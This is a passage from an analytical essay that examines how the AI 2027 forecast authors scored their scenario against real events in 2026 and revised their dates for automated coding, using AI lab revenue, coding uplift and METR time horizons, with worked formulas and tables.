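The first three groups make up 51 per cent of the total. The tracker's owner calls this broadly in line with the authors' 65 per cent, but the authors' figure is the speed of progress relative to the forecast, not a share of predictions. If every prediction came true at 65 per cent of the forecast pace, the tracker would eventually list all 53 as confirmed.

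The owner also argues that risks are arriving before the abilities that should have caused them. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software flaws by itself, roughly a year before Agent-2 does anything similar in the scenario. The owner writes in the same post that most capability predictions are running behind, which is hard to reconcile with a table that lists only four predictions of any kind as behind. Many of the late predictions may be listed under "emerging". Finding software flaws is itself a capability, so the example could equally suggest that AI's abilities are advancing unevenly.

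FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) is by one of the forecasters who worked on the original timelines, so it is only partly an outside view. It lists parallels between the scenario and events up to April 2026, such as the Pentagon contracting directly with a leading lab and Anthropic keeping Mythos Preview from the general public. China's small role in events counted against the scenario. The forecaster admits that a story is hard to score because nobody can say how many of its details ought to match. It is also easy to find matches when listing parallels. He found the resemblance unnerving, but his median date for an AI that could outperform a lab's best programmers moved only from 2032 to 2031.

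### The newer scoring

In his spring comments, Lifland said revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and valuation was "about on trend". A reader pointed out that the official valuations were $852 billion for OpenAI and about $380 billion for Anthropic. Lifland was using private trading in the companies' shares, which had put both slightly above $1 trillion. By the formula, OpenAI's official valuation would score 79 per cent against a prediction of $1 trillion, up from 44 per cent but still behind schedule. Lifland also noticed that the scenario seemed to show $3 trillion for December 2026, while the February post had given $2.5 trillion for the year. Against the $3 trillion figure, Anthropic was still about a quarter short on 4 December.

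The authors published a full update on 16 August 2026, with Brendan Halstead as a third author. AI Futures Project now estimated that real progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and averages used, and took 75 per cent as its central figure. If that pace continued, AI would automate coding in mid-2027, or in early 2028 if the pace were 60 per cent. Both dates are consistent with stretching the scenario's timeline, in which coding is automated after about 21 months.

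The authors changed what they counted between the two scores, so the rise from 65 to 75 per cent does not measure faster progress alone. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, and left out the Chinese lab's compute for lack of data. Removing the poor SWE-bench result would by itself have raised the average. They also began to estimate uplift separately for public and internal models, though the uplift score remained well below the others.

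Their largest error was now in predicting public attention to AI, which they had tracked with a survey that showed no increase. AI Digest's forecasters had made a similar mistake, expecting 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6 per cent did. In the discussion of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of the authors conceded that public attention perhaps did not belong in a calculation about timelines, since it does not make AI improve faster. Excluding it would have made the forecast dates earlier. A commenter agreed on that point, but trusted the survey over the authors' impression that people were talking about AI much more.

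The authors thought the scenario's early 2026 section, which centres on coding automation, had held up very well. The mid-2026 section had not, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects or made computing power an overriding national priority. They still considered 12 per cent a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI compute, although the chip counts suggest about half that.

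AI Futures Project had published no further scoring by late November. Using the same formula, Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion at the end of October would score

(81 − 5.5) / (46 − 5.5) ≈ 1.86.

This overstates how far ahead of schedule revenue is, because when sales grow exponentially, a lead of a few months becomes a very large difference in dollars. Anthropic took 22 months to reach a level that OpenBrain takes 28 months to reach in the scenario, so it was about six months ahead. Measured in time, the multiplier is 28/22, or about 1.27, which is the appropriate multiplier for adjusting the scenario's timeline.

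## How the authors used revenue to revise their timelines

Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed back their dates for automated coding in December 2025 and have brought them forward three times since. Revenue was among the reasons they gave in April 2026, and in August it became one of three methods in their forecasting model. Revenue did not move the dates much either time.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
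|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | mid-2032 | Corrections to the forecasting model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster progress on METR's coding tasks |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | slightly earlier | slightly earlier | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress |

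The forecast milestone changed twice, which makes the shifts in dates look smaller than they were. The original milestone was the superhuman coder, which does the work of a lab with 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo, Lifland and two colleagues replaced it with the Automated Coder (AC) in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). An AC only has to be as productive by itself as the lab's human programmers would be without AI. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates moved later in December even though the new milestone was easier to reach. In November 2026 they gave dates for a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which replaces a lab's scientists as well as its programmers.

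Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. AI Futures Project admits that it had not been clear about this before. Its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the authors had assumed there would be none.

### Why the dates moved later in 2025

Most of the delay came from the authors correcting their model. With Lifland's settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than one version of the April model. About two of those years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could automate coding. The old model had not accounted for the tendency of research to get harder as the easy improvements run out, and a bug had exaggerated the speed-up from partly capable AI. Three other changes added about a year each: new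 parameter values, slower growth in computing power and staff, and a limit on how many experiments a lab can run.

New evidence accounted for less of the change. Progress on METR's coding tasks, at 80 per cent reliability, had been slower than Lifland expected, but this explained only 0.6 years of the five-year revision.

Both men then chose later dates than the model's. Lifland moved his AC date from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, choosing 2030 when the models' estimates were 2027 and 2028, and was later glad he had. Kokotajlo moved his date from 2029 to 2030. He suspected that the fast progress since 2024 came from labs rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which they could not keep doing at the same pace.

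### Revenue as a cross-check

The December post also included a very simple revenue forecast, which extends the growth of AI sales until they make up most of the world economy. The leading AI companies had combined revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1 times annually. Reaching $100 trillion would take

ln(100,000 / 20) / ln 4.1 ≈ 6 years,

or until about the end of 2031. Kokotajlo considered this a decent proxy for the arrival of AGI and gave it some weight, though less than he gave the model.

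The much higher sales of 2026 bring this date forward by only six months. By late August, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $105 billion, about twice what the December trend implied. If revenue grew 4.1 times a year from there, it would reach $100 trillion in mid-2031. The future growth rate affects the date far more. Revenue would reach $100 trillion in late 2032 if it tripled each year, and in mid-2036 if it doubled.

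A reader asked why the authors trusted revenue less than their model, since revenue is harder to game than a benchmark and the size of the world economy gives an obvious endpoint. Lifland answered that the result depends on which company's revenue is extrapolated, such as OpenAI's or Nvidia's. He also thought a constant growth rate was a really bad assumption, because start-ups usually grow more slowly as they get bigger. A forecaster could allow for that by studying earlier start-ups, but none of them grew to the size of the world economy, so the method would predict that AGI never arrives. In his view, predicting when AI will break the usual pattern requires thinking about what AI can do, which is what the main model is for. A co-author broadly agreed but thought the gap between the two kinds of evidence was not huge.

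Kokotajlo said in advance that if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, he would take it as evidence for earlier dates, and if it only doubled or grew less, as evidence for later ones. He did not specify whose revenue he meant. By the end of October 2026, the leading company's run rate had at least quadrupled, as had OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, but OpenAI's alone had not.

### The first-quarter update

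On 2 April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. (These starting dates are a few months earlier than the ones in the December post.) In AI Futures Project's list of reasons, everything specific concerns METR's coding time horizon:

- METR had released a new version of its measurements, which showed a faster trend.
- Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued that trend.
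- Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo was impressed by Opus 4.6 and lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one.

The last two changes are large enough to explain Kokotajlo's whole move without revenue. Suppose the best AI can complete one-hour tasks and a working year is 2,000 hours. Getting from one hour to three working years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at 5.5 months each. Getting to one working year takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at 4 months each. That is 25 months sooner, and Kokotajlo moved his date by about 18 months. His model also lets the doublings speed up, so it would not give exactly these numbers.

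AI Futures Project then cited revenue as a sign of what was happening outside the tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue in early February, nine months after its release. Anthropic's total revenue had grown about tenfold a year, and the trend had continued past $10 billion. AI Futures Project did not quantify how much weight it gave either fact. It added that the 65 per cent pace from its February scoring would put AC in 2028, and that some lab researchers it respects expected automated research even sooner than it did.

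METR's measurements show whether an agent can complete well-defined tasks. Sales add to this evidence because a customer who keeps paying has presumably found the agent useful in a messy codebase with colleagues and deadlines. But Claude Code's sales were evidence about the coding agents of early 2026, which still needed supervision, and gave little indication of how soon agents could work unsupervised.

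In the comments, a reader asked how much the authors expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning by the end of the year. One author replied that extending the trends gave $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI, but found it hard to believe that Anthropic could get so far ahead with less computing power, since it would have to take chips away from research or earn much more from each one. Two months before the end of the year, Anthropic was at $81 billion, and OpenAI was still at $50 billion at the end of November. Anthropic did earn far more than OpenAI for each dollar it spent on compute. So far, revenue has followed the extrapolation more closely than the author expected.

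### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

By the summer, the authors wanted an alternative to time horizons. Nobody knows what time horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite length would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards, which can change the predicted date enormously. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had raised a similar concern in February, suggesting that time horizon was too poorly defined and that even rough estimates of uplift could narrow the range.

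*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 16 August, therefore added methods based on coding uplift and revenue. Coding uplift is how many times faster a lab's programmers work because of AI. All three of the model's methods estimate how capable an AI must be to count as an AC. The rest of the model then calculates when a lab will reach that level.

The revenue method has four steps.

1. The authors measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. In August the best AI scored 161, and the score was rising by 15 points a year.
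2. They take the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer, excluding chip companies such as Nvidia, and fit an exponential curve to it. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI, or tenfold a year at the current rate of progress.
3. They lower that growth rate. Anthropic had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected it to slow down soon, so their median estimates of current growth were between five and seven times a year.
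4. They guess what the leading developer's annualised revenue will be when it first has an AC, and read off the ECI score at which the curve reaches that figure.

With growth of six times per 15 points and Anthropic's run rate of $65 billion at the end of July, revenue in billions of dollars at an ECI score of *E* is

65 × 6^((*E* − 161) / 15).

This reaches $500 billion at a score of about 178. At 15 points a year, that takes just under 14 months, until September 2027.

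The authors based the forecast on ECI rather than the date so that it would reflect changes in the pace of AI development. If data-centre construction slowed and ECI rose by only 10 points a year, revenue would reach the same $500 billion in April 2028. If AI sped up AI research, it would reach that level sooner.

Step 4 is the weakest part of the method. No company has built an AC, so the revenue level can't be estimated from past cases, and the authors call their choices guesses. The resulting dates give a rough idea of the level those guesses imply. A reader quoted figures from the project's website in which the uplift method gave Kokotajlo a median of October 2027, and AI Futures Project reported that all three methods gave similar dates. If Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold to sevenfold a year and reached the AC level in October 2027, that level would have to be roughly $450 billion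 to $680 billion.

In the scenario itself, OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027 at a much lower revenue run rate, about $70 billion. Anthropic passed that level around the end of September 2026. The lower figure makes some sense because OpenBrain is not yet selling its best model. A lab's revenue when it automates coding therefore depends heavily on whether it sells its best AI or keeps it for research.

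### How much weight revenue got

Uplift got the most weight. It made up 49.9 per cent of Kokotajlo's forecast, according to the figures the reader quoted, and revenue and time horizon made up the rest. The authors preferred uplift because they had a clearer idea of how much of it an AC would need and expected it to follow a more regular curve. They considered time horizon a more direct measure of coding ability than revenue.

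With weights like these, revenue cannot change the overall forecast much. If revenue had a quarter of the total weight and its date moved two years later, the weighted average of the three dates would move six months later.

The uplift method also has serious problems. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an AC would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings and gives a date of May 2028. His full model gives October 2027 because progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the work. But he treated 1.04 times as something like a lower bound for the current speed-up, based on a METR study, while Anthropic's staff had put it at four times in an April survey. With the same doubling time, the lower figure gives spring 2030 and the higher one September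 2027.

The authors concluded that their timelines had become slightly shorter and that they could be somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods had "independently" given basically the same answer, so he narrowed his overall forecast slightly. He also moved it one month earlier to account for the 75 per cent pace in the August scoring. Lifland again moved his dates later to allow for unknown problems. Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model's 70 per cent chance of AC by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60 per cent.

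The three methods are less independent than Kokotajlo's remark suggests. They share assumptions about computing power, research progress and the effect of automation, and differ only in how they set the capability an AC needs. The same people also chose the uncertain numbers in each. They tried not to look at the results as they chose, but acknowledged that they could have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the output of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift values. The comparison with the scenario's pace is not a fully separate check either, because revenue and uplift are among the quantities compared.

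### Changing the growth rate and the target

The table below shows when a run rate of $65 billion at the end of July 2026 would reach various levels. It leaves out the model's feedback from automated research.

| Revenue level for AC | Growth of 10 times a year | 6 times | 3 times | 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250B | March 2027 | May 2027 | October 2027 | July 2028 |
| $500B | June 2027 | September 2027 | June 2028 | July 2029 |
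| $1T | October 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 | July 2030 |
| $2T | January 2028 | June 2028 | September 2029 | July 2031 |

The forecast looks robust to the choice of revenue level only if growth stays extremely fast. At the authors' growth rate, doubling the level delays AC by less than five months, so even a tenfold error would move the date by only about 15 months. If revenue only doubles each year, doubling the level delays AC by a full year, and a tenfold error moves the date by more than three years.

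A gradual slowdown would delay the lower revenue levels less than the higher ones. If revenue grew sixfold in the first year, threefold in the second and twofold in the third, it would reach $500 billion in October 2027, a month later than with no slowdown, and $2 trillion in May 2029, nearly a year later.

Results since August have made the growth rate harder to estimate. If Anthropic's revenue had grown sixfold a year, it would have reached about $102 billion by the end of October, but it reached only $81 billion. Its annualized growth was 14-fold over the whole year to that point and 2.4-fold over the last three months. At the faster rate, revenue would reach $500 billion in July 2027, and at the slower rate, in November 2028. Both rates are calculated from Anthropic's published figures, which don't show which period is the better guide to future growth.

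Accounting methods matter much less. Calculating OpenAI's September run rate with Anthropic's method adds about $20 billion, but revenue growing sixfold a year would add that much in just over two months.

### Whether growth can continue

Lifland's point about start-ups applies to the August method too. The authors responded by assuming that revenue would grow five to seven times a year instead of following the tenfold trend. This is cautious compared with Anthropic's past growth, but not with that of other companies. Epoch AI writes that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by even 100 per cent a year.

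Another commenter on the December post suggested a test of whether AI is an exception. Most companies find one successful product, then slow down as its market fills up. If AI labs keep more than doubling their revenue even at around $100 billion a year, they are probably releasing a series of new products, each useful in ways the last was not. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that level in August and look exceptional so far by this test, though OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn is the first real sign of a slowdown at that size.

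The authors did not think demand would run out soon. In April, one of them wrote that advertising alone could bring OpenAI $100 billion a year, and that coding agents could do the same.

A shortage of computing power seems a more serious obstacle. At Anthropic's ratio of $1.80 in revenue per dollar of compute, $500 billion of sales would require about $280 billion of compute a year, nearly three times what OpenBrain spends in 2027. To reach $500 billion that year, a lab would have to earn far more per dollar of compute than Anthropic does now. AI that can replace an engineer might earn that much, but then the growth forecast, which is supposed to predict when such AI will arrive, already depends on it.

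The authors acknowledge part of this problem. Their curve does not account for the share of computing power a lab uses to serve customers, or for the lab's profit margin on each answer. They tried to allow for both informally when choosing their growth rates.

### Prices, adoption and capability

A lab's revenue can rise without its AI getting better. Epoch AI thinks sales would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if progress stopped, because many potential customers have not yet adopted today's models. One reader of the August update said revenue was the method they would trust least, arguing that much of it came from corporate pilot projects and deals in which suppliers finance their own customers.

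The pilot-project explanation does not fit Anthropic well, because the ninefold rise in spending by its existing customers looks more like heavy use than experimentation. Wider adoption could still explain the rise, since a customer can spend nine times as much by giving the same agent to nine times as many employees.

As long as AI improves at a steady pace, the revenue method gives the same date whether revenue grows because of better models or wider adoption. The cause matters for step 4, because a lab that reached $500 billion by selling today's agents to every office in the world would match the revenue figure without having an AC.

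Prices can also make revenue understate capability. Another reader pointed out that if several labs have equally good models, competition could hold revenue down however capable the models become. For example, a lab with no competitors might charge $50,000 a year for an AI that does the work of an engineer who earns $100,000, but with three close rivals the price could fall to the cost of running it, perhaps $5,000. The same ability would then bring in a tenth of the revenue. The real labs are much closer together in capability than the scenario's, so a given level of revenue may correspond to more capable AI than it would for OpenBrain.

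### Whether high sales mean full automation

In the April discussion, an author suggested that revenue might work as a signal if sales of AI for coding looked set to overtake the combined income of all software engineers. For illustration, 20 million engineers earning $50,000 each would make $1 trillion a year. Claude Code's $2.5 billion in February 2026 was 0.25% of that. If its sales grew tenfold a year, they would reach $1 trillion around September 2028, fairly close to Kokotajlo's median at the time.

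This comparison assumes that companies pay for AI instead of engineers, but so far they have mostly paid for both. If an agent makes each engineer three times as productive, a company could reasonably spend more on agents than on salaries and still need the engineers. Sales would then pass the signal before AC arrived. But if competition pushed the price of an agent far below an engineer's salary, AC could arrive long before sales reached the signal.

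In the August discussion, a reader made the same kind of objection to uplift, asking how a large speed-up could show that a lab was ready to lay off all its programmers. The reader argued that uplift multiplies programmers' output, so without evidence that AI can work alone, a lab with no programmers should be expected to produce nothing. An author replied in AI Futures Project's comments that AI is continuously taking over more of the coding until it can do all of it, so the speed-up is a valid proxy for how much remains. The reader was not convinced, arguing that building a component to a programmer's plan is a different job from taking a manager's request and deciding what to build, and that a company with no programmers might have nobody who could make the request properly.

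The author's reply applies better to uplift than to revenue. If humans still have to do one part of the job, that part limits the whole team's speed, so a 20-fold speed-up is hard to achieve until almost everything is automated. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an October Ars Technica report on a study which found that coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code. Revenue has no such limit, because the labs are paid for the extra code whether or not anyone ships it.

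### The November revision

On 10 November 2026, the authors moved their dates much further than they had in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given only a 50 per cent chance of one arriving before 2029. In their model, an automated coder comes before a superhuman AI researcher, so their dates for an automated coder must now be in 2027 at the latest. For Lifland, that is at least two years earlier than his date in April.

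The reason was faster progress at Anthropic, not revenue. METR had estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which matches 2 raised to the power 0.8. That would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. In February, this speed-up had scored only 17 per cent.

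The new estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. At the low end, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of only about 1.2 times. The authors published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that their modelling could contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

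Anthropic's sales, by contrast, grew more slowly in the months before this revision than in the spring. Faster progress should bring faster sales growth on the August curve. One possible explanation is that Anthropic was doing its research with unreleased models. It had at least two by September, and both could speed up its work without bringing in revenue.
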